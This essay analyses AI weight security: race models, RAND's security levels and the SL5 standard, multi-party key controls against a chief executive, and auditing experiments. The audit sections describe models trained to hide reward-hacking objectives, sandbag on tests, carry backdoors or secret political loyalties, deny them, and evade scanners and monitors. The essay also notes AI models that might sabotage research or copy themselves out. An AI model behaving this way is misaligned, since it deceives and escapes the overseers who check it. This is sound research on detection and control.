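If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, every team chooses a safety level of s = µ/(en), capped at 1, which is full safety. The possibility of theft acts roughly like lower enmity, because losing matters less to a team that can copy the winner's AI. Suppose there are two teams and µ = 0.5. If the prospect of theft keeps enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If better security raises enmity to 0.9, the chance is 72 per cent. This supports the racing argument, with teams competing harder by reducing safety.

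The model also supports the reply about the leader's room to slow down. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the winner's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between teams, e. At maximum enmity (e = 1), a team with a lead of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3. If a theft during the race cuts the lead to 0.1, the safety level falls to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises from 70 to 90 per cent. The model's ending doesn't match weight theft, because the race is over once somebody builds the AI, and the model doesn't include a thief running a second copy with different precautions.

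Developers could also agree to make losing less painful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model to study a promise to share enormous profits from AI. With two firms, halving enmity from its maximum raises each firm's expected payoff by 50%, before counting any gain in safety. A sharing agreement can reduce the stakes much as theft does, without giving anyone else the weights.

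*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), a later paper in the line of work by Robert Trager and his co-authors, models developers that divide their resources between safety and performance. Higher performance can increase the resources needed for a given level of safety, and a parameter θ sets by how much. If θ is 0.5, doubling performance while putting the same resources into safety cuts safety by about 29 per cent. A thief is in a similar position because it gains performance without having set aside resources for the extra safety work. The match is imperfect because some of the original developer's safety work is in the weights, and the thief copies that too.

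*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) comes closest to modelling certain theft. Three labs compete for a commercial prize, and each bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. In an illustrative scenario, racing labs get from AI that automates AI engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6 per cent. If every lab's findings reach all the others immediately, the labs choose the slower pace without a rule, because none can get ahead and, since they share one frontier, each bears the full danger its research adds. If arriving early matters half as much for winning the prize, which is roughly the effect of an even chance of theft, the labs take 29 months and the chance of catastrophe is 49 per cent.

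Unlike this kind of sharing, real theft is secret, usually goes one way, and comes after a delay during which the leader keeps its head start. The thief then does its own research, so the two sides don't share a frontier. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who are the most likely thieves. The model assumes that computing power grows at the same rate whatever the labs do, so it can't show whether theft discourages investment. In the same scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two racing labs and 75 per cent with three. A theft that brings one more competitor to the frontier could therefore make the race more dangerous, even though sharing everything with everyone would make it safer.

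In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind, and also responded to what their opponent had just done. A leader with secure weights might therefore face a more reckless rival. But people playing a simplified game have much less to lose than a government or an AI company, so the experiment is weak evidence of how either would behave.

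### Secrecy and rival states

Theft also lets a state find out what its rival has built. habryka, a LessWrong developer who replied to tlevin, thinks this matters more than theft's effect on the value of winning. A state that fears its rival has a decisive model, and has no way to check, may race harder than one that knows the truth. habryka guesses that it would be best for the major nations to have access to each other's models, but is unsure whether better security makes racing worse overall. When someone in the thread suggested letting rivals query a model through a limited interface, habryka answered that the rivals could not easily tell whether it was the strongest model, or whether its developer had weakened it to deceive them.

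Armstrong and colleagues reach nearly the opposite result. In their model, the danger is lowest when no team knows anyone's capability, because a team that knows a rival is close cuts its safety precautions. But the teams in this model choose only once and cannot negotiate. Competitors who move repeatedly can agree to slow down as long as the others do, but only if they can see what the others are doing. Gan cites a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make such restraint harder to sustain. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can hinder trust and agreements. Knowing a rival's capabilities is therefore most useful when the two sides might reach a deal.

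In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Barnett and Scher (2025) ask, without answering, whether security could be harmful because it restricts international visibility. The question is most pressing in their Threat of Sabotage scenario, in which states hold back AI progress by threatening to wreck each other's projects with cyberattacks, corrupted training data or, at the extreme, strikes on data centres. Each state has to spot a forbidden project and respond before it succeeds. The security they describe for this scenario would stop terrorists from stealing weights but still let rival states watch and sabotage each other's projects.

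A state that cannot see inside a rival's hardened data centre may assume the worst and attack early, or refuse to accept limits because it can't check that the rival is keeping them. Barnett and Scher suggest early agreements against secret development, such as a ban on putting data centres in bunkers or submarines. They are unsure whether a balance based on sabotage would be stable, and they rate its risk of war as high.

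It would be very hard to set security at a level that lets rival states observe an AI project but not steal its weights. On RAND's scale, SL3 is meant to stop criminal gangs but not leading intelligence agencies, which could take the weights as well as learn about them. A better approach is to protect the weights strongly and let rivals monitor the project in other ways. Barnett and Scher list several, including inspecting data centres, tracking AI chips, monitoring power use and interviewing staff. These can reveal a lot about a project's size and purpose without giving anyone a copy of the model, although a developer could still understate what the model can do.

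Stolen copies would also make an agreement harder to enforce. If a model can automate AI research, a state might break out of an agreement quickly even with limited computing power. Barnett and Scher suggest countries might then have to delete such models and go back to weaker ones, and they think verifying this would be difficult. Verification would be harder still if one country had a stolen copy that nobody else knew about.

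## Engineering analysis: which controls bind outsiders and which bind insiders

A chief executive can misuse a model without stealing it, so a control that stops every thief may do nothing to prevent that misuse. The effect of weight security on concentrated power therefore depends on which controls a company chooses and who operates them.

### How RAND chose its controls

RAND first identified ways to steal weights, then used them to work out defences. The 38 attacks it identified fall into nine categories: running unauthorised code, compromising credentials, undermining the access-control system, bypassing the main security system, AI-specific attacks, gaining access to data or networks meant to be inaccessible, physical intrusion, supply-chain attacks, and human intelligence, which includes bribery and extortion. RAND included an attack if it found a real case, if most of the experts who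 commented thought the attack was new but likely, or if several experts said that unpublicised cases existed.

The experts then scored each attack from 1 to 5 for each of the five classes of attacker. A score estimates the chance that one operation succeeds against an ordinary technology company with SL1 defences. Success means getting closer to the weights, not necessarily taking them. RAND took the rough centre of the experts' opinions and discarded claims that known cases contradicted. It assigned the defence against each attack to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1. Eight of the attacks are probably beyond criminals and employees but within reach of states, so a company needs defences against them only at SL4 and SL5.

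The experts disagreed most about physical intrusion, supply chains, human intelligence and what states can do, so the evidence is weakest at the top of the scale. Fourteen of the 32 people interviewed worked at frontier AI companies. They know the systems well, but they would also have to work under the controls.

One of RAND's entries under human intelligence describes an organisation's own leaders secretly giving someone access, perhaps for money. This is the closest RAND comes to considering a disloyal chief executive, though the threat described is still a leader helping someone else get in. Some SL4 measures would also restrain such a leader. Under SL4, staff should know whom to tell outside the company, such as the FBI, if a senior official seems to be involved in illegitimate access. The security team should also be able to veto decisions that weaken security, even when the leadership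 wants them.

### What the SL5 standard adds

RAND described SL5 with a list of measures, some of which nobody had built. Thiergart and colleagues turn part of that list into specifications, written as additions to the US government's standard catalogue of security controls. Their first draft concentrates on what takes years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting.

The isolated network occupies rooms built to the standard that American intelligence agencies use for secret material. The most sensitive weights are kept in "weight enclaves" within the network, each confined to one building. Only tested and cryptographically signed code runs in an enclave, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. A physical limit on outgoing data is meant to keep the weights in even if every other defence fails. Most research happens outside the enclaves, on the wider isolated network,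 where AI models can run experiments in confined environments without full human review of the code.

The draft defines five levels of trust for staff. The company screens custodians, who hold the highest level, every 13 months, and at least one custodian must take part in approving any operation on the weights. Besides theft, the draft covers data that could corrupt a model during training. Later versions will probably deal more directly with AI models that try to sabotage research or copy themselves out of the company's systems.

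The standard leaves several decisions to the company's leaders. The company sets the capability threshold above which a model gets this protection, and it defines which commands need two approvals. Its own chief security officer or a site manager certifies the buildings. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. A chief executive who can replace the chief security officer can influence all of these decisions.

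### Ten controls compared

The table assumes that each control works as designed. The ratings are judgments from how the controls work, not test results.

| Control | Outsider | Employee acting alone | Chief executive | Does it leave fewer people able to notice misuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer copies of the weights | Makes theft harder | Makes theft harder | No effect | Hardly |
| Fewer authorised people | Leaves fewer people to bribe or deceive | Leaves fewer potential thieves | No effect, or helps him | Yes |
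| Isolated network | Stops most remote theft | Makes theft harder | No effect | Yes, if customers and most staff lose the model |
| Limits on outgoing data | Stop bulk copying | Stop bulk copying | No effect on use | No |
| Hardware that keeps weights encrypted | Stops most copying | Stops most copying | Stops misuse only if others must approve the code it runs | Slightly, because fewer researchers can examine the weights |
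| Logged interfaces | Help to detect intruders | Deter private use | Work only if he can't edit the logs or dismiss their readers | No, if enough people read them |
| Separation of duties | Forces a thief to compromise several accounts | Stops most misuse | Works only if he can't override or replace people | Sometimes, if each person sees only one part |
| Code review | Catches some tampering | Stops most tampering | Works only if reviewers can refuse him | No, it adds witnesses |
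| Fingerprints of the weights | Reveal tampering but not copying | Reveal tampering but not copying | Work only if someone else keeps the record | No |
| Multi-party authorisation | Forces a thief to compromise several people | Stops most misuse | Works only if enough approvers are independent of him | No, it adds witnesses |

The most effective controls against outsiders restrict copying. One arrangement that RAND suggests would let researchers run any code on a server that sends out no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, a thief who went unnoticed for a year would get about 3.5 gigabytes, or 0.35 per cent of a one-terabyte model. But 400 kilobytes is also about 65,000 words of plain text, so the limit would not stop a chief executive from having the model write a book-length plan for a coup and receiving it within the hour.

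RAND also suggests a looser version that gives up to 50 researchers a quota of one gigabyte a month each. It warns that a compressed copy, with 4 bits for each weight, might still perform well. If the original uses 16 bits, a one-terabyte model would shrink to 250 gigabytes. Such quotas protect against a lone employee much better than against a conspiracy. One researcher would need more than 20 years to take the compressed copy, but 50 working together, or a hacker controlling all 50 accounts, would need five months.

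Hardware could restrict insiders more tightly. In confidential computing, a protected area of the chip decrypts the weights, runs only approved code and returns only the model's answers. For SL5, RAND proposes a sealed module that could run and fine-tune a model but could not output its weights. Even the chief executive could not take the weights, but could still use the model through its normal interface. RAND acknowledges that the module would not prevent abuse of that interface.

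Cutting the number of authorised people does the most to help a chief executive who wants to act unobserved. At SL3, RAND would let at most 100 people run arbitrary code on the weights with limited output, at most 50 work with them directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 make copies. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe top levels of protection for algorithms that may also restrict where researchers travel and whom they talk to. The SL5 standard restricts what custodians can do after they leave, when they may be the people best placed to raise an alarm. Whether they could still go to a regulator would depend on how the restrictions are worded.

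A company can avoid much of this conflict by separating the right to see what a model is doing from the right to copy it. Hundreds of staff could read a record of which teams are using the strongest model, for what purpose and with how much computing power, without having access to the weights. At SL4, RAND calls for hardware that prevents anyone from editing the logs, for instance by sending them over a one-way link to a separate network. If that link led to an outside auditor, the chief executive could not secretly delete the logs.

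Several other controls make it harder to change a system secretly. RAND's SL3 requires two people to approve any update to sensitive code, and SL4 adds a wait of, for example, 24 hours so that others can see the change and block it. RAND also recommends regularly comparing security software with a hashed reference copy. A hash, or fingerprint, is a short number computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. A company could check its model weights the same way. A matching fingerprint shows that the model running is the approved one, but not that the approved model was free of a secret loyalty, which is a problem for audits. And if the chief executive officially alters the model, the new version gets its own approved fingerprint.

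### Five key holders

Multi-party authorisation is the control most often proposed for restraining the people at the top. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that companies could enforce it with split cryptographic keys. For example, a system can divide a key into five parts so that unlocking the weights requires any three of them.

Suppose each of the five key holders has a 10 per cent chance of being willing to join a plot, independently of the others. The chance that exactly three are willing is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.81 per cent, because there are ten ways to choose three people from five. Adding the chances for four and five gives a chance of about 0.9 per cent that at least three are willing. With a single key holder the risk would be 10 per cent, so sharing the key cuts it by a factor of nearly 12.

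Most of that gain disappears if the chief executive can appoint or pressure the key holders. If he can make all five comply, the risk depends only on whether he wants to, so a 10 per cent chance that he does puts the risk back at 10 per cent.

He doesn't need to control all five. The next table assumes that he is already plotting, and that each holder he doesn't control still has an independent 10 per cent chance of joining him.

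| Keys the chief executive controls | Chance that he gets three approvals |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9% |
| 1 | 5.2% |
| 2 | 27% |
| 3 or more | 100% |

Someone who controls two of the five keys needs only one of the other three keyholders to agree. That makes the five-key system weaker than one key held by an independent person, who would refuse nine times out of ten.

Requiring four approvals would cut the chance of success for a plotter who controlled two keys to 2.8 per cent, but it would also let any two holders block legitimate work. If each holder is unavailable one day in ten, a system that needs three approvals would be unable to approve work on about 0.9 per cent of days, and one that needs four on about 8 per cent.

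It also matters who chooses the approvers. Suppose copying the weights requires approval from two of 20 authorised employees, and a plotter can choose which two to ask. If each employee has a 10 per cent chance of being willing, there is a 61 per cent chance that at least two are. The plotter still has to work out which ones, and asking the wrong person could expose the plot. This is a good argument for having few approvers or assigning them at random, but not for having few observers.

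The 10 per cent figure is invented. Approvers can also fail to act independently without any pressure from above. Five honest people who hear the same false briefing about a national emergency may all approve the same request. The government catalogue behind the SL5 standard suggests rotating approval duties to reduce collusion. Rotation makes it harder for two colleagues to keep colluding, but it doesn't help if one person hires all the approvers.

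### Who could hold the outside keys

An outside key holder should be someone the chief executive can't easily appoint, pay, dismiss or deceive. Independent directors come closest to existing company practice, but a founder with voting control may be able to replace them. Auditors understand the technology, but they want to be hired again. A rival company might refuse requests too readily because it could gain by obstructing ordinary work.

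A government agency can resist a company, but it offers little protection against the head of state if it answers to them. A judge or a legislature's nominee would be better placed to resist the head of state, if they had technical staff. In a joint project between countries, an allied government could also hold a key. A sensible split of five keys might give two to the company, one to an executive agency, one to a nominee of the legislature's opposition and one to an independent technical body. If three approvals were required, at least one would have to come from outside the company, but the company and the agency could still collude to reach three. Requiring four would prevent this but cause more delay.

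Giving outsiders parts of a split key need not make theft much easier. A single part contains no weights, and a spy who stole one would still need two more and a way into the building. But the holders need enough information to judge a request, and that information may be worth stealing.

Vetting could undermine the custodians' independence. Under the SL5 standard, an operation on the weights requires a custodian, and the company decides who becomes one. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is good enough against the most capable states and say that companies may need the government's help. But if one agency clears every custodian, it can veto anyone who would watch the company or the agency's own use of the model.

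Requiring five people's approval makes sense for rare and dangerous actions, such as copying the weights, removing safeguards, running the model without logs, or giving a secret project a large share of the company's computers. Five people can't approve every question that someone asks a model, so everyday misuse would have to be caught through the logs. A chief executive could still do a great deal without taking any action that requires approval.

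### When the holder can rewrite the system

If the company's own engineers maintain the approval software, the chief executive can tell them to change it. RAND says nobody should be able to bypass approvals with an override command or by reaching the files another way. At SL5, it also rules out any alternative method of recovering the keys. These rules are mainly meant to stop thieves, but they would also obstruct an executive. Any change to the approval system should need the same approvals, followed by a delay.

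Hardware can make the rules harder to rewrite. The SL5 standard requires AI chips to accept only firmware (a chip's built-in software) signed by the manufacturer, even if an attacker fully controls the computer around them. This makes the chipmaker a sort of outside key holder, because the AI company can't change the firmware alone. But someone must also approve the programs that use the weights, and that would normally be the company. To restrain its chief executive, an outside body would need to hold one of the keys that sign those programs.

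The standard also calls for remote attestation, in which a chip proves cryptographically which software it is running. Thiergart and colleagues want this mainly so that people sending sensitive data can check that the machine is genuine. An outside monitor could use the same proof to check that the machine was running the approved logging and approval software, without receiving the weights. This may be the most promising control for protecting against both thieves and leaders.

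A chief executive could still get round the system by training the next model on computers without these locks, or by setting the company's threshold so that its best model doesn't qualify for protection. An outside body would therefore have to know where the company's large computers are and what it trains on them. A new frontier model needs a data centre and many people, or many AI workers, so a secret attempt would take time and leave traces. The owner can probably defeat the system eventually, but the controls are useful if they force him to act openly, or slowly enough for a board, court or government to stop him.

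### What the controls cost

Some controls barely slow research, such as keeping fewer copies of the weights and not storing them on laptops. RAND thinks companies could carry out most of its urgent recommendations within about a year if they prioritized them.

Many existing tools for debugging models and studying their internals need full access to the weights, so they don't meet RAND's SL3 interface requirements. A company would have to rebuild these tools or confine their users to an isolated room. This could make secret loyalties harder to find, because researchers looking for them often need to examine the weights. At SL4, popular machine-learning software would probably fail a strict security review, and the company would need a security team of about 100 people.

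SL5 could rule out training one model across several sites. The standard doesn't allow direct network links between enclaves, and staff must carry any large transfer between them on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues give a speculative example in which sites train separately and exchange their updates once a day by physical delivery. Programmers used to seeing the result of a change immediately would have to wait for testing and signing before their code ran in an enclave. The wider network allows faster work, which should limit the damage to research, but the standard doesn't estimate how much the work would slow down.

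Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect protecting ideas at the top levels to reduce productivity more than protecting weights would, because it restricts more of people's daily work.

Controls on the chief executive may disrupt work less than an isolated network does. An isolated network affects every researcher every day, whereas asking five people to approve a handful of major actions each month would delay only those actions, by hours or days. Leaders may still dislike these controls because they limit leaders' authority and bring outsiders into company decisions.

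### How secure developers are now

Published commitments are a poor guide to current security. Several companies have voluntary policies that promise stronger protection as their models become more dangerous, but RAND found in 2024 that these policies did not yet contain concrete security plans. The SL5 task force thanks OpenAI's chief information security officer (CISO) and Anthropic's deputy CISO for contributing to its document, but says this doesn't imply they endorse all of it. The task force wants companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to do so, but no company has to switch.

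The outside estimates are rough. In 2024 RAND said that frontier companies had not fully implemented its urgent recommendations, which include centralising copies of the weights, giving fewer people access, and running programmes to detect disloyal staff. SL2 already requires companies to keep weights only on servers, so any developer with weights on laptops, as described in the FAR.AI talk, was below SL2.

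Security may have improved by 2026. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that most frontier developers may already use the lower-level measures on their scale for protecting ideas. They say developers could probably begin the third level now, which suggests that many had not completed it. This is only indirect evidence about weight security, which is measured on a different scale. SL5 still looks out of reach, since Thiergart and colleagues report that the commercial AI chips they examined lack some of the protections it needs. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on the computer's main processor to isolate memory and check code, and the threat models for commercial chips exclude physical attacks.

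This evidence is consistent with developers being around SL2 or SL3, but a particular company could be well above or below that. Outsiders also have no agreed way to check. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports what more than 20 leaders and experts thought the field most needed. Methods for auditing AI companies' security ranked seventh in importance, confidential computing fourth and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth. Some of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security audits to AI companies and, as the paper discloses, could profit from its recommendations. Still, the lack of a common audit is a problem, because a legislature can't tell whether a company has reached the security level it claims.

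### Can anyone keep out a state?

Pessimists can point to past attacks on American intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft. The public record probably understates what states can do. Companies may fail to detect intruders, and many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of top-level state operations they knew of had never become public.

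Optimists can reply that some defences don't depend on spotting the intruder. If the only cable out of a building is too slow to carry the weights in a useful time, a secret software flaw won't make it faster. RAND compares its proposed module to the hardware that protects the master keys for internet security certificates, which are extremely sensitive but in constant use. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because a certificate key is tiny and does one simple job, while a frontier model takes up terabytes and has to run across many chips.

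RAND also recommends redundancy. It asks for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, each strong enough to hold if all the others fail. If a state had a 50 per cent chance of getting through each layer, it would get through two layers 25 per cent of the time, four about 6 per cent of the time and eight about 0.4 per cent of the time. As with the key holders, this calculation assumes that the layers fail independently. One corrupt administrator, or one flawed chip used throughout the system, could defeat several layers together.

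RAND estimated in 2024 that the missing measures might take about five years to develop, which fits the SL5 task force's target of 2028 or 2029. But the task force has not settled whether private vetting can work, whether long-distance links can resist a state, or whether anyone can reliably detect malicious data before it reaches a model. Thiergart and colleagues say that existing defences against malicious data are not good enough and that researchers need a breakthrough. Companies can probably make theft slower, more expensive and easier to detect, but it is too early to be confident that they can defeat a top-priority operation by the United States or China.

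A company might therefore reach SL4 and go no further. That would stop criminals and most employees who wanted to leak the model, but perhaps not the few states most able to use it for repression. Limits on outgoing data, encrypted hardware and shared approval would still be worth having, because they make theft harder without hiding the model's use from anyone. Measures that hide its use from the company's own staff are harder to justify if a foreign intelligence agency could get the weights anyway.

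## Audit experiments: whether tampering with a model can be detected

Approval rules can make it harder for a chief executive to plant a secret loyalty in a model, but they can't show whether he has already done it. Somebody he doesn't control has to examine the model to find out. The most thorough examinations use the weights or the training data, and a security-conscious company keeps outsiders away from both. Weight security does little harm to detection if audits work well enough without that access, but otherwise it may leave nobody outside the company able to check the model.

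Researchers study this with auditing games. One team trains something undesirable into a model, and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is.

### Finding a hidden objective

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, a 2025 paper by Samuel Marks and colleagues, set the pattern for later auditing games. They trained a model to pursue a reward-hacking objective, meaning it sought high scores from its training process instead of doing what its trainers wanted. They then trained it to conceal this. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that simply asking the model about its aims never worked under realistic conditions. Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts, could recover the objective, but they require access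 to the model's internals.

One model and four teams are too few to measure how well audits work. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise on 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, with an AI agent as the auditor. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and had been trained not to confess to it. The agent could make ten guesses about each model, and one correct guess counted as success.

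With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The best tool, which raised this to 58 per cent, wrote varied fragments of text and had the model continue them without the usual chat format. This can reveal things that are concealed in the model's answers as an assistant. Tools that read the model's internals did less well. The hardest models had been trained on example conversations and had the stronger training against confession. On these, the average success rate was 22.2 per cent, and no tool added more than 2.1 percentage points. Every model had something to find, so the experiment doesn't give a false-alarm rate.

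This is fairly good news for weight security, because a company can let auditors use the best of these tools without giving them the weights. But the tools that examine a model's internals may have done poorly partly because the agent used them badly. When the agent audited a model that cheated at programming tests, a sparse autoencoder pointed to competitive programming, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. A better auditor might have asked about programming.

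### What training data adds

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) gives a more direct comparison of kinds of access. An AI agent looked for harmful fine-tuning, which is extra training given to a finished model. These are its results when it could wrongly accuse only 1 per cent of the harmless cases:

| What the agent could use | Harmful cases caught |
|---|---|
| Questions put to the models | 1.4% |
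| Standard test scores | 19.4% |
| Training data | 23.1% |
| All the tools in the experiment | 56.2% |

When the agent could only ask questions, it flagged harmful cases barely more often than harmless ones. Adding tools didn't always help, and with one combination that included the training data, the agent caught only 4.2 per cent of harmful cases.

Even the best result gives limited reassurance. Suppose someone has tampered with 100 models out of 10,000. At these rates, the agent would catch 56 of them and wrongly flag 99 others, so only 36 per cent of the flagged models would have been tampered with. Among the models that passed, about 0.45 per cent would still be tampered with, compared with 1 per cent before the audit.

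### A loyalty to one politician

Lamerton and Roger built models much closer to the kind that could help someone seize power. They trained Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes, up to 32 billion parameters, to favour one politician. The models encouraged violence or sabotage when a user held extreme views and acting on those views would help this politician. Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants. The loyalty appeared in about 70 per cent of the conversations designed to trigger it, and in at most 1 per cent of similar conversations about other politicians.

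Auditors who used five fixed questioning techniques never detected the loyalty, even when they knew what kind of user triggered it. When they knew the politician's name, they succeeded 0 to 17 per cent of the time on the main models, depending on the technique. None of these techniques produced a false alarm on the original models.

An auditor could test every suspect, but testing 50 possible beneficiaries with 50 possible triggers, at 20 conversations per pair, would take 50,000 conversations. Checking a model for loyalty to a company's leaders is easier in one respect, because the auditor knows whose names to try first. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* similarly argues that a loyalty to a particular person gives defenders something specific to look for.

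Checking the training data worked better. An AI monitor rated 100 randomly chosen conversations from each training set. Where one conversation in eight promoted the loyalty, five of the seven that the monitor rated most worrying were real examples. Where only one in 32 did, one of the three rated most worrying was real, and a single real example would be enough to start an investigation.

This depends on the auditor getting the real data. A chief executive who had planted the loyalty could hand over a cleaned copy, or could have planted it using examples that look innocent. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* treats company leaders as a main concern partly because they have direct access to the systems that train models. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* warns that someone with such access could also corrupt the monitor, and cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned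 examples were enough to put a backdoor in a safety filter. Forethought recommends auditing the training code as well as the data and the model. It would also help if the company logged fingerprints of its training data as it used the data, and the chief executive couldn't edit the logs, because a chief executive planting a loyalty would then have to start hiding the evidence before training began.

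### Models that hide what they can do

A leader who wants exclusive access to a capability might train the model to do badly when outsiders test it, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect this. A red team prepared five models. Two did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were harmless but had distracting habits.

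The auditors could question the models and read their internal activity, but not train them. After 160 person-hours, they had classified one of the five correctly. They missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they found the sandbagging model they had missed, but still got three of the five wrong.

Training was more useful for recovering the hidden ability. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too, so improvement didn't prove that anyone had tampered with a model. But a legislature worried about exclusive access mainly needs to know what a model can do, and auditors could tell it that without proving why the model had done badly before.

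Training can also make models more candid. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes fine-tuning GPT-4.1 to report its hidden objectives. On one question about them, its F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, rose from 0 to 0.98 out of 1. On a question about harm, it reached only 0.32. A developer planting a loyalty would probably train the model to deny it, as Sheshadri and colleagues did with theirs, so auditors couldn't rely on a confession.

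Auditors also need time. The 160 hours in the sandbagging game are a week of full-time work for four people. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators had a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

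### Finding a backdoor

A backdoor makes a model behave in a particular way when its input contains a particular trigger. Much of the current work on detecting backdoors began with Anthropic's 2024 sleeper agents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that linear probes, simple statistical tests on a model's internal activity, separated triggered inputs from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 99 per cent. Given one randomly chosen input of each kind, the probe scores the triggered one higher more than 99 times in 100.

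The probe detects a backdoor only when something triggers it, so it would have to run all the time inside the company's data centre, where the chief executive might have it switched off. A determined developer might also make its results unreliable. In the sandbagging game, the red team caused false alarms by training harmless models to overuse double negatives.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that looks for dormant backdoors. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that created the backdoor, so the scanner gets the model to reproduce pieces of its training data. It then checks which phrases have an unusual effect on the model's internal activity, and ranks the likely triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed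 response, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. Thirteen is a small sample, and a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still have a 25 per cent chance of flagging none of them.

The scanner needs the model's files, so an auditor can't use it through an ordinary interface. Microsoft tested it on models of up to 14 billion parameters and found that backdoors producing varied responses were harder to detect than those producing a fixed one. A loyalty that takes a different form in each conversation would probably be harder still to detect. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes another method, which found phrases similar to a sleeper agent's trigger, such as "deploy", but none of them activated the hidden behavior. Such phrases would give an auditor a reason to investigate further but wouldn't prove that someone had tampered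 with the model.

### What a fingerprint cannot show

A fingerprint reveals only changes made after it was recorded, so a fingerprint of the finished model cannot reveal a loyalty planted during training.

Auditors also have no clean copy to compare the model with. Training a second frontier model as a check would be extremely expensive, and its weights would normally differ from the first model's even without tampering. Fingerprints taken during training wouldn't solve this, because training is supposed to change the weights.

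Some loyalties may not be in the weights. A company can give a model standing instructions or connect it to a stored memory, and a fingerprint of the weights covers neither. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions a deployed frontier model that consistently checked one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. That doesn't prove anyone planted a loyalty, but auditors need to examine the whole system people use.

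Fingerprints help connect an audit to a particular model. Without them, a company could show auditors one model and run another. Publishing a fingerprint doesn't help a thief, because nobody can reconstruct the weights from it.

### Bringing auditors to the weights

According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most outside evaluations today are black-box, meaning that evaluators see only a model's inputs and outputs. Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access reduces the chance of missing something dangerous but increases the risk of theft. An evaluator who sees the probabilities behind a model's outputs may be able to work out the model's size and parts of its design, and one who sees its internal signals might recover some of the weights.

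They think companies can manage these risks, and several arrangements would keep the weights on the premises. The last column is a judgment about what could go wrong if the company itself is the suspect.

| Arrangement | What auditors could do | Main security risk | How a dishonest company could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special interface to the company's servers | Read some internal activity and fine-tune the model remotely | Reconstructing parts of the model from the outputs | Connect the interface to a different model |
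| Secure room on the premises | Use almost any tool on the company's machines | A disloyal auditor | Supply altered software or a different model |
| Protected hardware | Run agreed tests without seeing the weights | A flaw in the hardware | Refuse the tests most likely to find the loyalty |

Protected hardware is the least ready. Charnock and colleagues say such tools probably need to handle large computations more efficiently, and that secure enclaves still require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

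A secure room would fit even the strictest security plans. Thiergart and colleagues already expect researchers to study models' internals inside the weight enclaves, so auditors could work there too and take out only their findings. Suppose a model has 100 layers, each producing 10,000 numbers per token, stored in two bytes each. A full record for one token would be two megabytes and take five hours to transfer out at RAND's suggested limit of 400 kilobytes an hour. A probe's result for the same token takes up only a few bytes. Auditors could therefore do a thorough audit inside the enclave even if tight limits on outgoing data ruled out analysis elsewhere.

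The bigger problem is that the company normally decides which software may run in an enclave, so auditors would need a right to bring in their own tools after a security check. They would also need proof from the chips that the model they are examining has the same fingerprint as the one in use.

Securing weights doesn't have to restrict access to training data, but protecting algorithmic secrets might. One solution is to use a clean team, whose members can see confidential material but take no part in their organisation's competitive decisions.

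### Would a real loyalty be harder to find?

A hidden loyalty planted by a capable developer would probably be harder to detect than the ones tested so far. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, so their hidden behaviours may be easier to find than ones spread through it. The loyalties that researchers have built so far are also narrow. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* lists as an open question whether anyone can yet build a broad one, in which the model decides when to act and what to do. Such a model would have no fixed trigger for a scanner to find. Its developer could also run every published audit on it and keep training until it passed.

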